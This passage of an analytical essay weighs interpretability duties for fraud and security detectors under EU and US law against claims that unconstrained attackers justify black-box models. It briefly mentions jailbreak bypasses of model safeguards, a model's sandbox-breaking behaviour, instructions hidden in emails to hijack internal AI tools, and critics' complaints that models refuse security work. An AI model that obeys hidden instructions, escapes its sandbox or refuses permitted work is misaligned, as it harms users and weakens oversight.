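The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so Article 86 probably has no practical effect before then.

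Systems already in use on the new dates will have to follow the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing a scorecard with a neural network would probably count as a significant change, but retraining a fraud detector on new data probably would not.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

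The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies, and it has no general exception for fraud detection. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

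The leading case on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). After an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied suggested that CK's credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

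An expert appointed by a Vienna court proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The company would also have to list the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's answer.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, so publishing a model's weights is not enough, even if the model is interpretable. A company may use a black box, but the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining the decision.

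The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data about them would have changed the result. For the invented payment in the section on fraud, an account age of five years instead of two days would have cut the estimated chance of fraud from 27% to 2.2%. An Explainable Boosting Machine shows this directly, but a bank using a model with a thousand decision trees could get an equivalent figure just as easily by changing the account's age and running the model again. That figure would be exactly true of the model, while a SHAP explanation may not be.

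A true statement about one change may still leave out most of the procedure, and the Court left it to the national court to decide what would be sufficient. The words "actually applied" also make an unfaithful explanation risky. This uncertainty and risk give companies a reason to prefer models that are easy to explain, even though the law doesn't require them.

The Court's suggestion creates a problem for fraud teams, because fraudsters want to know what change would have reversed a decision. But companies can't simply refuse to answer. Austrian law had generally denied people access to this information if it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court rejected that rule. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

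A fraud detector's rules could qualify as a trade secret if they are valuable because they are secret and the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect them. The GDPR also lets national laws restrict the right of access where this is necessary and proportionate for preventing or detecting crime. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was about credit, not fraud, so it doesn't settle how much weight the risk of evasion should get.

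### Credit, banking and defence rules in the United States

US law requires reasons mainly when a lender turns someone down. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the specific main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

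A lender can therefore use a black box if it can identify the true reasons for each refusal. As in Europe, the difficulty is getting those reasons right. A lender that relies on a post-hoc explanation and sends an applicant the wrong reasons has broken the rule, even if the letter is clear.

Bank supervisors are more concerned with how banks manage their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks to test models independently, monitor their results and document them in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with a model could learn how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. Such documentation is easier to write for a scorecard than for a neural network, but the guidance did not prohibit either. Supervisors can revise guidance without new legislation, so the 2011 wording may not reflect what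 they expect now.

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One was that AI should be "traceable", meaning that the relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. An operator could have an appropriate understanding of a neural network's strengths and failures without being able to follow its calculations. The principle is a policy, not a statute, so the department's leaders can reinterpret or replace it. Readers can't tell from the 2020 text alone how much force it has today.

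### Money laundering and the duty of silence

Under anti-money-laundering rules, banks are expected to understand their systems well enough to defend them to supervisors. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards, treated the difficulty of explaining AI systems as an obstacle to their adoption in a 2021 report on new technologies, but did not prescribe a type of model. In 2022, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, published principles calling for accountability and openness about the use of AI, but warned that openness should not help criminals evade detection.

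The law often requires secrecy towards customers. FATF's standards forbid "tipping off", or telling a customer that the bank has reported a suspicion about them, and US law does too. A bank may therefore have to explain an alarm fully to its supervisor but be forbidden to mention the resulting report to the customer.

Under an EU anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027, banks may use AI to decide whether to accept or keep a customer, but a person must have a meaningful part in the decision. Customers can ask for an explanation and challenge the outcome, except in relation to reports of suspicious activity.

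### Three systems under these rules

The table applies the rules to three typical systems.

| System | What the affected person is owed | What operators and supervisors are owed | Can it be a black box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner on office computers | Normally nothing when it quarantines a file | In the EU, technical documentation on the product's security from December 2027 | Yes |
| Bank's automatic fraud block | In the EU, usually a reason for the block, and an explanation and human review if the effects are serious. In the US, usually no statement of reasons under Regulation B for a payment refused at the checkout | Documentation, testing and monitoring of the model | Yes, if the bank can give true reasons when it has to |
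| Military cyber-defence tool | No explanation under the AI Act | Under the 2020 US principle, an appropriate understanding for personnel and methods that auditors can examine | Yes |

The documentation duty for the malware scanner comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices. The Act doesn't require anyone to explain why the scanner flagged a particular file. The legal position changes if the employer connects the scanner to decisions about people. For example, an employee who was automatically suspended because of an alarm could argue that the suspension was a significant automated decision under the GDPR.

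The fraud block is the hardest case because the customer's rights depend on how serious the block is. Delaying a small purchase by a few minutes probably has no "similarly significant" effect, but closing an account probably does. The stakes can be small, since the Austrian courts applied the right to an explanation to CK's €10 contract.

Involving an analyst doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 either. In an earlier case about SCHUFA's credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. If a bank's analysts approve nearly every block that a vendor's model recommends, those recommendations could also count as automated decisions.

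The EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive separately requires a bank that blocks a card to tell the customer why, unless this would compromise justified security reasons or break another law. The bank could say it suspects unauthorised use without revealing which data raised the fraud score. In the US, Regulation B generally doesn't count the refusal of a single card purchase as an adverse credit decision, and it doesn't cover debit payments. But if a bank uses a fraud model to reject an application for an account with a credit line, like those in the BAF datasets, the applicant can usually demand specific reasons.

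The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, excludes cyberspace capabilities, so a program that blocks intrusions by itself does not need approval under it. A defence ministry can still require interpretability in a contract, but as the buyer it can waive that requirement if the best available detector is a black box.

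## Whether attackers are really unconstrained

The duties in the previous section bind only defenders, so the fourth premise of the handicap argument, that attackers face no such limit, is true as a matter of law. Whether this justifies lighter demands on defenders depends on what else limits attackers, and on whether attackers' freedom changes how much a rule burdens those who follow it.

### The case for freeing defenders

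The most careful official version of the argument comes from Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the reasoning that Chismon published in September:

1. Attackers know whether an attack has worked, because the exploit runs or the malware contacts its owner. Automated tools handle such clear signals well.
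2. Defenders often have no clear sign of success.
3. A failed attack merely fails, but a mistaken defence disrupts a live system. A bad patch, for example, can cut off a company's remote access.
4. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". None of Chismon's reasons is about interpretability, but a supporter of the handicap argument could argue that another restriction would put defenders, who are already slower, too far behind.

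Critics of AI companies' safety guardrails make the complaint more bluntly. An article on longform.social describes attackers as "unconstrained by procurement rules, compliance obligations" or central safety enforcement. Forkast cites the Hugging Face break-in to argue that defenders will inevitably respond too slowly if they follow protocols that attackers ignore. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security teams to track how often AI models refuse their requests. The rules in these cases hurt defenders by limiting what a model would help with. An analyst whose request is refused gets no help from the model, whereas one who must use an interpretable model still has a detector, though perhaps a weaker one.

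The best reply to Chismon's argument starts from the same facts. Most of this asymmetry would remain after deregulation, because repealing a regulation would not stop a bad patch from cutting off remote access. Someone who has to answer for an action also has good reason to want to know why the system proposed it, so the need for accountability makes readable evidence more valuable to defenders even though it slows them down.

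### An attack still has to work

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research organisation RAND, asked how easily an enemy could hide a valuable military target from AI that searches aerial images, radar and radio signals. They first trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, the picture collection from the transparency experiments. It classified 73% of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge:

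| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even the attacker who knew nothing made the network useless, but these attackers could edit the digital images directly. An enemy on the ground can't do that without breaking into the network that carries the sensor data, and anyone with that access could do more destructive things. Otherwise the enemy has to use stickers, paint or reflective surfaces, which may have to fool several kinds of sensor at once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies. Methods that don't target the AI are often cheaper and more effective.

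Malware authors and chatbot users face a lower barrier because they supply the file or prompt themselves. Their main limit is that the altered file must still run, or the altered prompt must still get a useful answer. The RAND result is therefore little evidence of how often attackers can evade malware detectors or probes that detect misuse.

Zhang and colleagues also draw a lesson from the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio equipment. The side that noticed a failure sooner and replaced the equipment faster gained the advantage. For AI systems, they estimate that developing a response takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. The time needed to notice the attack varies most, because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. An interpretable detector might shorten that time by showing its owner where to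 look, but they did not test this.

### Faster and cheaper attacks with old methods

AI has made cyberattacks cheaper. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step. Developers designed these frameworks for companies to test their own security. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found they work faster than people without such tools, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or buy access to other models from illegal resellers.

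However, the NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An organisation with an exposed key gains far more from removing it than from being allowed to use a black-box detector.

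The attackers' speed can also expose them. The NCSC describes the frameworks' activity as noisy and easy to detect, although later frameworks may be stealthier. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) lists signs of such attacks. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's required term for AI.) One sign is the name of a widely used framework, "artex", in the text that a program sends to identify itself to a website. Others are rapid bursts of requests, and accounts with names created within seconds.

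A one-line rule can look for "artex", but attackers can easily change the word, and the FBI warns that they may fake this text after their first scans. Bursts are harder to disguise, because an attacker who slows down gives up some of the speed that AI provides. Some attackers may accept that loss, and slowing the Mirai attack was enough to hide it from Kitsune.

The scale of the rise is uncertain. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary, notes that the FBI gave no incident count and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. It also cites evidence that restricting the tools after release does little. Artex was no longer available on the code-sharing site GitHub after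 8 October, but a search of data collected up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels. About 90% of them had first appeared after the removal, although some belonged to researchers and security testers.

The finding that attacks are not novel may soon be out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The November findings concerned what attackers were actually doing, whereas this test measured the capability of the strongest models. How quickly attackers catch up depends partly on whether they can get models that strong.

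### Restricted access to the strongest models

Some AI companies give defenders better tools than they give the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Fable blocks high-risk requests, such as a request to write an exploit, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A criminal with an ordinary account therefore gets weaker help than an approved defender.

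Anthropic tested several models on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, a more widely available model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Members of the public would be using models with their safeguards on, so this difference of about 150 vulnerabilities understates the defenders' advantage. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding vulnerabilities.

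Defenders can also benefit without using Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't ask the model behind it to write an exploit. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber models for vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

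This asymmetry favours defenders, and it depends on black-box models. Defenders would lose the advantage if a rule allowing only interpretable models covered tools for finding vulnerabilities as well as detectors. The rule would also do less good for those tools than elsewhere, because engineers can reproduce a reported flaw and test the patch without understanding the model that found the flaw. By contrast, a fraud team often can't check a model's score until the cardholder complains weeks later.

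Illegal resellers and people who find jailbreaks can get around restricted access. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* attributes this partly to a report that claimed users could bypass the safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned by July with a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases. The export controls had also interrupted approved defenders' access.

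Restrictions also shift power to the companies that vet users. Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A small security team that hasn't applied, or was rejected, has the same restricted model as a criminal. Better tools for finding flaws help only if someone fixes the flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck.

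### What an opponent's freedom does not show

A company that misses 20 more malicious files a day because of an interpretability requirement would miss the same 20 if malware authors had to obey it too. Critics who say the requirement weakens defenders therefore need to compare detectors built with and without it, rather than describe the attackers.

Attackers do benefit in one respect from being free to use black-box models, because the speed and low cost that the NCSC describes come from language models, which are of this kind. The opacity itself doesn't help attackers, but no interpretable model can do the same work. Defenders who need similar tools, such as an agent that searches their own network for exposed keys, would lose a lot under a rule that allowed only interpretable models.

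Rules for defenders also exist to protect people who are neither attackers nor defenders. In its warning, the FBI lists internet addresses that attackers have used, but tells organisations to investigate before blocking them, because harmless services may now use some of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, though they act in fewer than 5% of sessions. A false alarm can leave an honest benefit claimant without money for weeks, and that claimant has the same interest in fair treatment whether or not fraudsters obey the law. An interpretable model is one way to protect that interest, but a strict limit on false positives or a quick appeal might protect it better.

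### When speed or a missed attack matters more

The opposing case is strongest when waiting does serious damage. The FBI recommends that organisations automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems, and let staff review the activity afterwards. But for internal AI tools that read material from outsiders, it recommends that a person approve any payment or change to records before it happens, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in an email or invoice.

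A simple calculation shows when acting first makes sense. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the extra damage if containment of a real attack waits for review, and C the damage from containing a harmless system. If a review would catch every false alarm, acting at once does less damage on average when

p·L > (1 − p)·C, which means L/C > (1 − p)/p

For the company in the first section, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate produces alarms that are real 8.7% of the time, so delay would have to do more than ten times as much damage as a mistaken containment to justify acting first. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, delay would need to do only about as much damage as a mistaken containment, and at 0.01%, about a tenth as much. Isolating an office laptop for ten minutes could easily meet this threshold if ransomware is spreading, but stopping someone's benefits for a month rarely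 would. The NCSC's framework for judging automation likewise covers how many systems an action reaches and whether staff can reverse it.

The need for speed is an argument against requiring human review before a system acts, not against interpretable models. A short rule list can act as fast as a neural network and is usually faster. Speed counts against the interpretable model only if that model also detects fewer attacks or raises more false alarms.

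Where one missed attack could be catastrophic, as with requests for help making biological weapons, a detection rate a few percentage points higher may matter more than everything gained from understanding the model. Defenders then have good reason to use the best black-box detector, alone or alongside a readable one. But automation has its own dangers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the US, the UK and three allies have warned that problems are harder to spot when AI agents act faster than people can review them. Chismon also thinks automated defence isn't yet ready to be relied on.

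### Four policies and who pays for them

A regulator who wants some assurance about a detector could require an interpretable model, allow a black box but require a readable check of its alarms, give auditors access to the system, or only test how well it performs. The table compares these four policies for a bank with 100,000 account applications, 1,000 of them fraudulent. It uses Martins and colleagues' detection rates for LightGBM and for FIGS, the best interpretable model in their test. For the second policy, it assumes that reviewers confirm 80% of the correct alarms and 40% of the false ones.

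| Policy | Frauds stopped | Honest applicants rejected | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models only | 210 | 990 | The bank and others who lose money to the extra fraud |
| Black box with interpretable review | 202 | 396 | The bank, which pays the reviewers, and applicants who have to wait |
| Disclosure to auditors alone | 252 | 990 | The bank, which pays for the audit, and rejected applicants, who have to trust it |
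| Performance testing without interpretability | 252 | 990 | The bank, which pays for tests, and anyone harmed by a fault that the tests miss |

In this example, a bank limited to interpretable models misses 42 more frauds than it would with the black box, and wrongly flags no fewer honest applicants. Applicants might still benefit if the bank's staff could find and correct an unfair rule, but applicants couldn't find it themselves unless the bank also disclosed the model. The loss in detection would be smaller in tasks where the two kinds of detector perform similarly, and a bank that now uses handwritten rules might catch more fraud by switching to an interpretable model.

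Interpretable review has the greatest potential to protect honest applicants, but the result depends on the reviewers. If they confirmed only 60% of the correct alarms, the bank would stop 151 frauds. Anthropic's code-scanning service already combines black-box output with human review. It gives each flaw a category, a severity rating and a confidence rating, and a person must approve every patch. Engineers can test a patch before approving it, but fraud analysts have no such test, and post-hoc explanations didn't make them more accurate in the experiments by Amarasinghe and colleagues. A bank that adopted this policy should therefore measure its reviewers' decisions, not just ask whether they find the explanations helpful.

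Disclosing the detector's details only to auditors keeps them from most attackers, unless they leak from the auditor. How useful this disclosure is depends on what the auditors can learn. If the detector were a thousand decision trees, they could check the training data and the bank's records, but they couldn't follow how the trees reach a verdict. They would have to run tests, much as under the fourth policy, though access to the model would let them run many more, such as changing an applicant's age and seeing whether the score changes.

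Performance testing puts the fewest limits on defenders and measures what matters most to potential victims. But a detector can pass for the wrong reasons, as the random forest in the Heartbleed test did. Jacobs and colleagues knew which new attacks to try because a readable imitation of the forest had shown them what to look for. A regulator relying on performance testing would need new attacks for every round, ideally from people who hadn't built the detector, and separate false-positive rates for different groups of customers.

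One organisation could also follow different policies for different actions. A bank might let a well-tested black box hold a payment for ten minutes, but require a person to examine the evidence before closing the customer's account.
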